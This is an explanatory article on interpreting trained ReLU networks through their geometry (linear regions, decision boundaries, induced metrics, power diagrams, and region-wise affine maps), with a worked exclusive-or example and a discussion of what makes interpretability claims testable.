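# The geometry of trained neural networks as a route to interpretability: linear regions, decision boundaries and induced metrics

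## Three geometric descriptions of a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule by which the trained network sorts its inputs, and inspecting the parameters, which can number in the billions, does not reveal it. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover such rules, or at least useful partial accounts of them.

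One approach treats the network as a geometric object. An input of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the network divides that space into pieces, assigns its points to classes, and stretches some directions while flattening others. Mathematicians can define these effects exactly, as linear regions, decision boundaries and induced metrics respectively. It is harder to determine whether these objects explain anything about what a network has learned.

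### From input to probability

The basic component of a network is a *unit*. It multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum $z$ through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, and the one that matters most for the geometry, is the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

A unit is *on* when $z$ is positive, so that the number passes through unchanged, and *off* when the output is zero.

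A *layer* is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. It computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input vector, $W$ is the matrix of the layer's weights and $b$ is the vector of its biases. The function $Wx + b$, which multiplies $x$ by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector, is an *affine map*. The vector $h$ is a *hidden representation* of the input, and the next layer takes it as its own input. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) shows that without the nonlinear step, two layers give $W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, which multiplies out to a single affine map, and the same happens with any number of layers. A deep ReLU network can therefore compute more than an affine map only because its units switch on and off.

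In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, the *logit* of that class. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, softmax turns the six logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 into probabilities of roughly 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. Softmax keeps the order, so the class with the highest logit has the highest probability, and one can find the predicted class without computing probabilities.

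The remaining vocabulary concerns derivatives. The *gradient* of a single number with respect to several variables is the list of its rates of change, one for each variable. Training uses the gradient of the *loss*, a measure of the network's error on the examples, with respect to the weights and biases, and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss. The geometry mostly needs a different derivative: hold the weights fixed and ask how the outputs respond to a change in the *input*. Each output then has its own gradient, and these gradients form the rows of a matrix, the *Jacobian* $J$. If the input changes by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $J\delta$. (The same works for a hidden representation in place of the output.)

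### Regions, boundaries and distances

Take a ReLU network and one input, and note which hidden units are on and which are off. That list is the input's *activation pattern*. Now move the input slightly. As long as no unit switches, every ReLU either passes its number along or returns zero, and the whole network reduces to one affine map from input to logits. A *linear region* is a maximal connected set of inputs on which a single affine map holds. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, describe the entire network as a tiling of input space, where each tile $\omega$ has its own matrix and vector:

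$$f(x) = A_\omega x + c_\omega \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } \omega$$

The description in terms of linear regions is exact, though even a modest network can have an enormous number of regions. We might be able to use them to identify which computation the network applies to a given input. Inputs in different regions generally go through different affine maps, but the division between regions may or may not follow a distinction that a person would recognise.

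A *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, so the predicted class changes when an input crosses it. In a plane the boundary is usually a line or a curve, and in the space of images it is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Its position determines how far a photograph of a cat is from an input that the network would label a dog, and in which directions such inputs lie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance and curvature of boundaries in input space and found that both depended far more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer what a network has learned from its boundary, since it suggests that the boundary shows differences that accuracy alone misses.

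Two inputs can receive the same predicted class even though their hidden representations are far apart. An *induced metric* measures a small input change by the length of the change it causes in a chosen layer or output, and is computed from the Jacobian. It shows which differences between inputs the network responds to, and how strongly. For example, brightening a scan of a handwritten 3 alters every pixel, while closing the two open loops alters only a few and produces an 8. A network trained on digits should ideally magnify the second change relative to the first, and the induced metric is a way to check this. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to hidden layers and track the factor by which the network enlarges or shrinks a small patch of input space.

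The study of linear regions grew out of work on piecewise-linear functions. As part of that work, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) compared how many pieces deep and shallow networks can produce. The induced metric has older roots in kernel methods, which classify inputs using a chosen similarity function. In 1999, Burges worked out the geometry of common kernels, and Amari and Wu proposed improving a classifier by expanding the space near its decision boundary.

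### A network small enough to check by hand

The function *exclusive-or* takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit cannot compute it because such a unit divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that interest in neural networks first collapsed after Minsky and Papert published results of this kind in 1969.

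One hidden layer is enough to get around it. Jurafsky and Martin present a solution with two hidden ReLU units, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and co-authors. The version here keeps their hidden layer and changes only the output, dropping a final ReLU and subtracting 0.5 so that the sign of the score gives the class:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
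$$f = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.5$$

The network predicts class 1 where $f$ is positive and class 0 where it is negative. In the terms used above, $f$ can be treated as the logit of class 1, with the logit of class 0 fixed at zero. The results for the four corners are as follows.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $f$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
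| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A single unit would get the last row wrong. There $h_1$ has risen to 2, but $h_2$ has switched on, and its weight of −2 cancels the rise. The network can illustrate what a region, a boundary or a metric is, but it is not evidence about what training tends to produce, because people chose its weights by hand.

### What a tested explanation requires

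Every ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine map on each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, state this for any setting of the weights and biases, so it holds for a network with random weights and for the same network trained on handwritten digits, whether the labels are correct or scrambled. Finding that a classifier of medical scans has linear regions is therefore no evidence of what it learned. The same is true of finding a decision boundary or an induced metric. Any network that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and any differentiable map induces a metric, though the metric may be degenerate, giving some input changes zero length.

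The particulars can be informative: where the boundaries run, which affine map applies to which inputs, which directions the network stretches, and how all of this differs from what random weights would give. The general theorem guarantees that the description of the network is exact, but it can't explain the network.

An explanation based on the particulars of a network's geometry needs a prediction that could fail, an untrained network as a control, a comparison with a simpler account of the same result and, ideally, an intervention. Most of these requirements come from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field had relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures.

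A useful hypothesis about a trained network makes a prediction that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos start from the claim that neurons which respond selectively to some feature are the "foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute. The claim that such neurons should exist is refutable but weak, since they might exist and do nothing. In their strongest version, switching off neurons selective for curves, for instance, should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also give a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing the right combination should reduce accuracy more. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues state a refutable geometric hypothesis, that networks trained to classify learn to magnify areas near their decision boundaries. The magnification could have turned out to be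 uniform, or greatest elsewhere. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends a related test for methods of measurement, which is to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent when it is in fact absent.

**An untrained control** repeats the same measurement on a network with random weights. This control has exposed problems in several popular methods. The best-known case is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after every parameter of the network was reinitialised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found that a dead fish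 had "significant" responses to photographs. The paper reports a similar result for language models, in which a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a fully randomised model could predict the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

The choice of random network matters too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters with ones trained on randomised copies of those models. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features a person might be able to name. In many settings, the standard scores for how nameable the features were came out similar for the trained models and the randomised copies. Copies with weights redrawn to match the trained weights'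 mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the model's own starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the overall size of the weights is responsible. If so, larger weights could explain some or even all of a gap between a trained network and its starting point. For induced metrics, part of the baseline can be derived from theory. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that very wide shallow networks with random Gaussian weights and smooth activation functions induce a spherically symmetric metric, which has no tendency to follow any particular class boundary.

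**A simpler account.** Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency maps often looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the trained network. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised language models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), which would explain much of their apparent meaning. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a difference from the randomised models that the standard scores had missed. Geometric descriptions need a similar check. If images in the same linear region usually share a label, the reason may simply be that they lie close together in pixel space, since nearby images often share a label anyway. The regions would add to the explanation only if they predicted labels better than pixel distance does.

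*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by the claims it can support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a pattern of activations predicts refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, because an earlier part of the computation might cause both the pattern and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist with a new kind of prompt.

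By this standard, a count of regions or a map of magnification is the weakest kind of evidence, because it shows only an association. Moving an input across a decision boundary gives stronger evidence, because it shows what the output depends on near that input, but it does not intervene on the network's internals. To show that a particular region boundary matters, researchers would have to alter the units that create it and check that the behaviour changes as predicted. Even that test can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one that the network normally uses may not change the behaviour.

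## Linear regions: how a ReLU network divides its input space

A unit in the first hidden layer, with weight vector $w$ and bias $b$, is on where $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and off elsewhere. The boundary, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, is a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. It is perpendicular to $w$ and lies at a distance of $|b| / \lVert w \rVert$ from the origin. Each first-layer unit adds one hyperplane, and together they divide the input space into pieces within which no first-layer unit switches on or off.

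On any one piece, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_1$, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A second hidden layer brings its own matrix $D_2$. For two hidden layers followed by an affine output layer, this gives

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2 \big( W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 \big) + b_3 = Ax + c$$

$$A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad c = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3$$

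The weights and biases are the same for every input, and only $D_1$ and $D_2$ vary. The activation pattern is the list of their diagonal entries, so it determines the affine map. Huchette and colleagues write out the same product for any number of layers. The matrix $A$ is also the network's Jacobian at every input with that pattern, which is why some researchers use it to explain individual predictions.

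Boundaries from the second layer bend where they cross boundaries from the first. A second-layer unit is on where $v \cdot h + a$ is positive, where $h$ is the output of the first layer. On each first-layer piece, $h$ is an affine function of $x$, so the unit's boundary is flat there. When the input crosses the hyperplane of first-layer unit $k$ and turns that unit on, the sum gains the term $v_k (w_k \cdot x + b_k)$. This term is zero on the hyperplane, so the boundary continues without a gap, but its normal vector changes by $v_k w_k$, which makes it bend. In their 2024 overview, Balestriero and colleagues describe this as folding, and boundaries from a third layer fold wherever they meet a boundary from either of the first two.

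A small example shows the bends. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and let the second layer consist of the single unit

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

The first layer cuts the plane into its four quadrants. Where both inputs are positive, the boundary of $g$ is the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Where only $x_1$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero and the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 1$. Where only $x_2$ is positive, it is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$. So the boundary runs up to (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1), and then left. It never enters the quadrant where both inputs are negative, because $h$ is constant there.

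That untouched quadrant is an extreme case of the *bottleneck effect*. Huchette and colleagues explain that, on a given piece, a layer's output can have no more dimensions than the layer has units that are on. If only one first-layer unit is on, the layer's output varies only along a line, so two second-layer units can cut the piece into at most three parts instead of four.

### Convex sets and linear regions

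The inputs that produce a given activation pattern form a convex set. The pattern specifies whether each first-layer unit is on or off, and each of these requirements is a linear inequality in $x$. Where they all hold, the second-layer sums are affine functions of $x$, so the second layer's requirements are also linear inequalities, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The set is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, which is convex. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the result layer by layer in this way. Convexity implies that if two photographs share a pattern, so does every pixel-by-pixel blend of them.

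A linear region need not be convex, because different patterns can produce the same map. In the example above, seven patterns occur, one in the quadrant where both inputs are negative and two in each of the others. In three of the seven, $g$ is off, so the output is zero. The inputs with these three patterns form one connected region, so the network has five linear regions. The merged region contains (2, −2) and (−2, 2) but not their midpoint, the origin, where $g$ equals 1.

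Papers define linear regions differently. Huchette and colleagues define a region by its pattern. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) defines it by its map. Wei and colleagues also define it by its map, but they count patterns. Most of the counts below are of patterns.

In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, both hidden units depend on the inputs only through the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$. They compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$, so their boundaries are the parallel lines $s = 0$ and $s = 1$.

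| Range of $s$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $f$ | Gradient of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | off | off | −0.5 | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | $s - 0.5$ | (1, 1) |
| above 1 | on | on | $1.5 - s$ | (−1, −1) |

The fourth pattern, with $h_2$ on and $h_1$ off, is impossible because $s$ would have to be above 1 and below 0 at once. The network therefore has three linear regions, all strips, and here each region corresponds to exactly one pattern. The maps on neighbouring strips agree where the strips meet (at $s = 1$ both give 0.5).

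### How many regions there can be

Two lines that cross would make four regions. To see how many a larger number can make, add lines to a plane one at a time. A new line crosses each of the $m$ existing lines at most once. The crossings divide it into at most $m + 1$ segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The maximum therefore runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. Pascanu and colleagues use this argument to illustrate a general result, Zaslavsky's theorem of 1975, by which $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions make at most

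$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. A layer of $n$ units reaches this maximum whenever its hyperplanes are in general position, which rules out parallel pairs and coincidences such as three lines through one point. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, the sum equals $2^n$ and every pattern occurs. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, the sum grows roughly like $n^d / d!$. A scan of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a layer of only 100 units can already realise all $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

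Deeper networks can make more regions with the same number of units, because a layer can send several regions to the same set of outputs. Each cut the next layer makes in those outputs then appears in every one of those regions. The simplest case is in the exclusive-or network, where $h_1 - 2h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at $s = 2$. Doubling this quantity and feeding it into an identical pair of units gives a result that rises and falls twice over the same range. Each further pair doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers with 20 units in total make 1,024 strips between $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, while a single layer of 20 units can make at most 211 regions in the plane.

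Pascanu and colleagues turned this kind of copying into a general bound. With $k$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_k$, some choice of weights yields at least

$$\left( \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor \right) \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n_k}{i}$$

regions, where the brackets mean rounding down. In 2014 Montúfar and colleagues improved the bound by raising each factor in the product to the power $d$. If every layer has at least $2d$ units, both bounds grow exponentially with depth. The advantage appears even in tiny networks. With two inputs and eight hidden units, one layer makes at most 37 regions, while Pascanu and colleagues construct two layers of four that make 44. With twelve units the figures are 79 and 176.

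These theorems show how many regions a network can have when its weights are carefully chosen. Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that networks with typical weights have far fewer. They proved that the average number of activation patterns in a randomly initialised network grows no faster than the total number of hidden units raised to the power $d$, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the count stayed near this level during training, even when the networks were trained to memorise data.

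Counts by Wei and colleagues also show no sign of the number of regions growing exponentially with depth when the number of units is fixed. They trained small networks and counted the regions inside a box running from −1 to 1 in each input. For four inputs and 64 hidden units, they found 188,312 regions with a single layer, 256,653 with two layers of 32, and 163,502 with four layers of 16. The figures come from separate experiments on width and depth, so small differences mean little.

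### Capacity and content

The number of regions measures capacity, meaning how many pieces an architecture can use to approximate a complicated function. It gives much less information about which function a network has learned.

For a network with one hidden layer, the numbers of inputs and hidden units determine how many regions the whole input space has, unless some hyperplanes are parallel or otherwise degenerate. Training can move the hyperplanes without changing this count. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained such networks on randomly generated clustering problems. With four inputs and eight units, every network had exactly 163 regions, the value of the binomial sum. A count inside a bounded box is more informative because it depends on where the hyperplanes cross. With two inputs and 16 units, Wei and colleagues found 43 regions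 in their box, out of a possible 137 in the whole plane.

The exclusive-or network shows that a change in the number of linear regions can mean little. If its second hidden unit is replaced by $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.01x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the two boundary lines are no longer parallel and cross at (100, −100). The missing fourth pattern now occurs beyond that crossing, which raises the number of regions from three to four. The new region is about 140 units from all four corners, and the predicted class at each corner stays the same.

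Architecture, by contrast, can greatly change the number of regions. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image. On the same two-dimensional slice of input space, a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits had 318 regions, while a convolutional one had 8,814 despite having fewer parameters. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect from *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output. After training, their network with four such connections had 21,263 regions, compared with 7,026 for the same network without them. A likely reason is that residual connections reduce the bottleneck effect by letting information past a layer even where most of its units are off.

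The regions share weights, so their rules are not learned separately. The ten-layer zigzag has 1,024 strips, but it repeats one pair of units ten times, and changing a single weight would shift many strips at once. Pascanu and colleagues regard this dependence as a benefit, because a network with so many independent pieces would badly overfit its training data. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) argue in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that a fuller description needs to include which patterns occur, how their regions fit together, and what algebraic relations hold among their maps.

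### Power diagrams

The regions can also be described exactly as a *power diagram*, which at first looks more promising for interpretation. A power diagram generalises a *Voronoi diagram*, which starts from a set of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It gives each centre an extra number, the radius term $\rho$, and assigns a point $x$ to the centre $\mu$ with the smallest value of $\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 - \rho$. Increasing a centre's radius term enlarges its region.

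Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that every layer of a ReLU network divides its input space into a power diagram with one centre per activation pattern. For a pattern $q$, treated as the set of units that are on, the centre and radius term are

$$\mu_q = \sum_{k \in q} w_k, \qquad \rho_q = \lVert \mu_q \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{k \in q} b_k$$

The reason is short. Expanding the square gives

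$$\lVert x - \mu_q \rVert^2 - \rho_q = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2 \sum_{k \in q} (w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every pattern, so the winning pattern is the one with the largest sum. The sum is largest when it includes exactly the units for which $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ is positive, which are the units that are on at $x$.

For the exclusive-or network, both weight vectors are (1, 1) and the biases are 0 and −1.

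| Units on | Centre | Radius term |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (2, 2) | 6 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 1) | 0 |

The last row is the impossible pattern. It has the same centre as the second row but a smaller radius term, so its power distance is larger than the second row's at every point and its cell is empty.

It would be tempting to read the centres as prototypes, as though the layer stored a typical example for each region and compared new inputs with it. The table already shows the problem. The centre of the middle strip is (1, 1), where $s = 2$, but the strip only covers values of $s$ from 0 to 1. The centre lies outside its own region. In a deep network each region made by the earlier layers gets a power diagram of its own, and Balestriero and colleagues found in an image classifier that the centres moved further from their regions with depth.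 The centres are easy to compute, since each is a sum of gradients with respect to the input, but they needn't resemble anything the region contains. (Power diagrams reappear in work on language models, with vocabulary items in place of activation patterns.)

The same paper reports a more basic obstacle to treating regions as categories. In standard image classifiers, the researchers never found two images from the dataset in the same region, at any point from initialisation to the end of training. Images began to share regions only when the researchers drastically shrank the network and looked at the cuts made by its first few layers.

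### Computing the regions of a trained network

For small networks, every region can be listed. The procedure starts from any input and records its activation pattern, which gives one linear inequality per hidden unit. Most of these inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. An inequality forms a wall of the region if, once it is relaxed slightly, some point can violate the original inequality while satisfying all the others. Checking this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers. Each wall leads to a neighbouring region whose pattern differs in one unit. Repeating the procedure for each new neighbour eventually reaches every region.

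Gaines and Bi use this method on the whole input space and record which regions touch. Their largest complete listing has about 5 million regions, for a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units. Wei and colleagues work through one layer at a time inside a bounded box. They found about 2.3 million regions with four inputs and four layers of 32 units, and about 2.1 million with five inputs and a single layer of 64. These networks are very small by current standards, and the number of regions grows too fast for any solver to list them all in much larger ones.

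Image classifiers have far too many inputs for every region to be listed, so each group simplifies the problem. Gaines and Bi start from a hidden representation with five dimensions for handwritten digits, or ten for small colour photographs, and study only the layers after it. Even then, they had to stop at 8 million regions for the photographs. Humayun and colleagues keep the original input space but study only a flat two-dimensional slice of it. On a slice, every boundary is made of straight segments, so their program can find where the segments cross and identify the polygons between them, one layer at a time. In 134 seconds, it found 132,000 regions of a randomly initialised one-layer network with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find roughly 1,000 regions of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

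The complete listings also show how regions fit together, which a count does not. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for degenerate weights, a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, the number of faces on a $d$-dimensional cube, regardless of the network's width and depth. For example, three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions and form nine segments. Each segment borders two regions, so a region has 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours on average. As the number of lines increases, this average approaches the bound of 4.

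The regions are also surprisingly close together, measured by the number of walls between them. For networks with four layers of 16 units, Gaines and Bi counted about 620,000 regions with four inputs and 5 million with five. They estimated that the shortest route between any two regions crosses at most about 76 walls with four inputs and 71 with five. They also proved an upper limit on this maximum that depends on the network's width and depth but not on the number of inputs.

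They found that in three trained networks, regions containing training examples tended to have more neighbours than other regions. They don't have a full explanation. One possible explanation is that large regions tend to have more walls and are also more likely to contain a training example, in which case the pattern need not reflect anything learned. Repeating the measurement on networks with random weights would help to settle this.

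### What a slice hides

The regions of an image classifier are usually shown in two-dimensional slices, which are exact for the points they include but give almost no information about the shape of the regions. Humayun and colleagues report an average of four corners per region for every architecture and dataset they compared. Gaines and Bi's theorem would lead us to expect this, because a ReLU network restricted to a plane is itself a ReLU network with two inputs ($d = 2$), for which the theorem's limit of $2d$ is 4. In the full space of 784-pixel scans, the limit is 1,568. A region that appears as a quadrilateral in a slice may have hundreds of walls that the slice doesn't cross.

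Slices also exaggerate distances. The shortest path from an input to a wall runs perpendicular to the wall, and a randomly oriented plane contains only a small component of that direction. In $d$ dimensions, the distance to a given wall within the plane is typically about $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the true distance, or about 20 times for a 784-pixel scan. An input that looks far from every wall in a slice may therefore be very close to one in a direction outside the slice.

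Slices are more useful for estimating the density of regions. Humayun and colleagues found that statistics such as the average size of the polygons around an image varied little between random orientations, so one slice may be enough to compare how finely a network divides the space around different inputs. However, many published slices are chosen to pass through three particular images rather than oriented at random. All other points on such a slice are weighted combinations of the three images, and these combinations usually don't look like natural photographs.

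### Smooth activations

The exact account covers any piecewise-linear activation, including *leaky* ReLU, which has a small nonzero slope where a ReLU would be off. It does not cover the smooth functions that many newer networks use. A common one is the Gaussian error linear unit or GELU,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z \, \Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $z$. ReLU multiplies $z$ by a gate that is either 0 or 1. GELU replaces the gate with a probability, namely the chance that the unit would be on if one added standard normal noise to $z$. The 2024 overview by Balestriero and colleagues notes that a probabilistic view of this kind extends their results to several smooth activations, though it names Swish, a close relative that uses a different smooth gate, and not GELU.

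A soft gate such as GELU replaces each sharp wall with a band in which the unit is partly on, so there are no exact activation patterns. Far from the band, GELU is almost the same as ReLU (at $z = 3$ it gives 2.996, and ReLU gives 3). Inside the band the two differ noticeably (at $z = 0.5$ GELU gives about 0.35, and ReLU gives 0.5).

Replacing both ReLUs in the exclusive-or network with GELUs, while keeping all the weights, gives outputs of about −0.18 at (0, 0), 0.34 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −0.23 at (1, 1). The predicted classes are still correct, but the slope with respect to $s$, which was exactly 1 throughout the middle strip, is now about 0.6 at its centre and varies from point to point. Multiplying the hidden units' weights and biases by 10 and dividing their output weights by 10 returns the slope there to almost exactly 1. The same rescaling would leave a ReLU network's function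 unchanged. How well linear regions describe a GELU network therefore depends on how large the inputs to its units typically are, which researchers would have to measure for each network.

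## The linear map inside a region as an explanation of one prediction

Listing every region of a large network is hopeless, but finding the region that contains one particular input takes a single pass through the network. The affine map on that region reproduces the network's output for the input exactly. This makes it a natural candidate for explaining individual predictions, and Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, proposed using such maps to interpret, diagnose and simplify networks. (Other researchers have extracted linear maps from language models, a case that comes up later.)

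### From weights to class templates

The previous section gave the matrix of the affine map as $A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$. In other words, one takes the network's weight matrices, sets the row of every hidden unit that is off to zero, and multiplies. In the exclusive-or network, only $h_1$ is on when $s = x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so the second row of the first matrix disappears:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

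When $s$ is above 1, both units are on and both rows stay:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The constant $c$ is whatever remains of the output, $f(x) - Ax$. It is −0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, gave the rows of $A$ an appealing interpretation. In an image classifier, the row $a_i$ for class $i$ has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. The score for the class is

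$$z_i = a_i \cdot x + c_i$$

and the product $a_i \cdot x$ is large when the bright pixels of the row coincide with the bright pixels of the input. The row therefore acts as a *template* for the class. Engineers have long used fixed templates in this way to detect known signals in noise. A ReLU network differs in that its templates change from region to region.

Inside the region, the output equals $Ax + c$ exactly. Each class's score is the inner product of the input and one template (a row of $A$), plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The templates and constants therefore fully account for the prediction, which is an argument that the map explains it.

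One practical benefit of the affine map's exactness is that its explanations are repeatable. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) compared rankings of feature importance from the map with rankings from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that treat the network as a black box and typically rely on random sampling. The map gave the same ranking in all 50 runs with different random seeds. Across datasets, the average correlation between rankings ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP. Any calculation without random sampling would repeat perfectly, so this result doesn't show that the map's ranking is a good explanation.

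Every step of the argument is true, but the argument applies equally to a network with random weights. There are also reasons to doubt that a template is as informative as it looks.

A template may simply copy the input. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that, in an idealised network with unlimited flexibility and a cap on the total size of the templates, training makes the template for the correct class a positive multiple of the training image and every other template a negative multiple. In real networks trained on handwritten digits, they found that greater capacity brought the templates closer to this pattern. A template that resembles an 8 may therefore show only that the input was an 8.

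The constants can also matter more than the templates. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then classified the test images with $Ax$ alone. When they trained the network without biases or batch normalisation (a step that recentres and rescales the numbers inside the network), the templates reached 76.0% accuracy. With biases, dropping $c$ reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 66.5%. With both biases and batch normalisation, dropping $c$ reduced it from 80.6% to 34.6%. The constant $c$ combines the biases of every layer and changes between regions, so it is not just a fixed preference for common classes.

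A template's appearance is partly arbitrary too. Adding the same vector to every row of $A$ changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between templates affect the prediction.

Finally, the map does not determine how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Multiplying each coefficient by the input's value gives one measure of contribution, but the product depends on where the feature's scale places zero, so measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit would give different contributions for the same prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives a closed formula for attributions in ReLU networks, but only after assuming how to divide the credit for an indicator function, which equals 1 inside a given set and 0 outside it.

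### Three inputs to the exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or network is simple enough to compare the map with everything the network does. The last two columns below give the straight-line distance from each input to the nearest region boundary and to the nearest decision boundary. (The decision boundaries are the lines $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$, where $f$ is zero.)

| Input | $f$ | Class | $A$ | $c$ | To region boundary | To decision boundary |
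|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.4 | 1 | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

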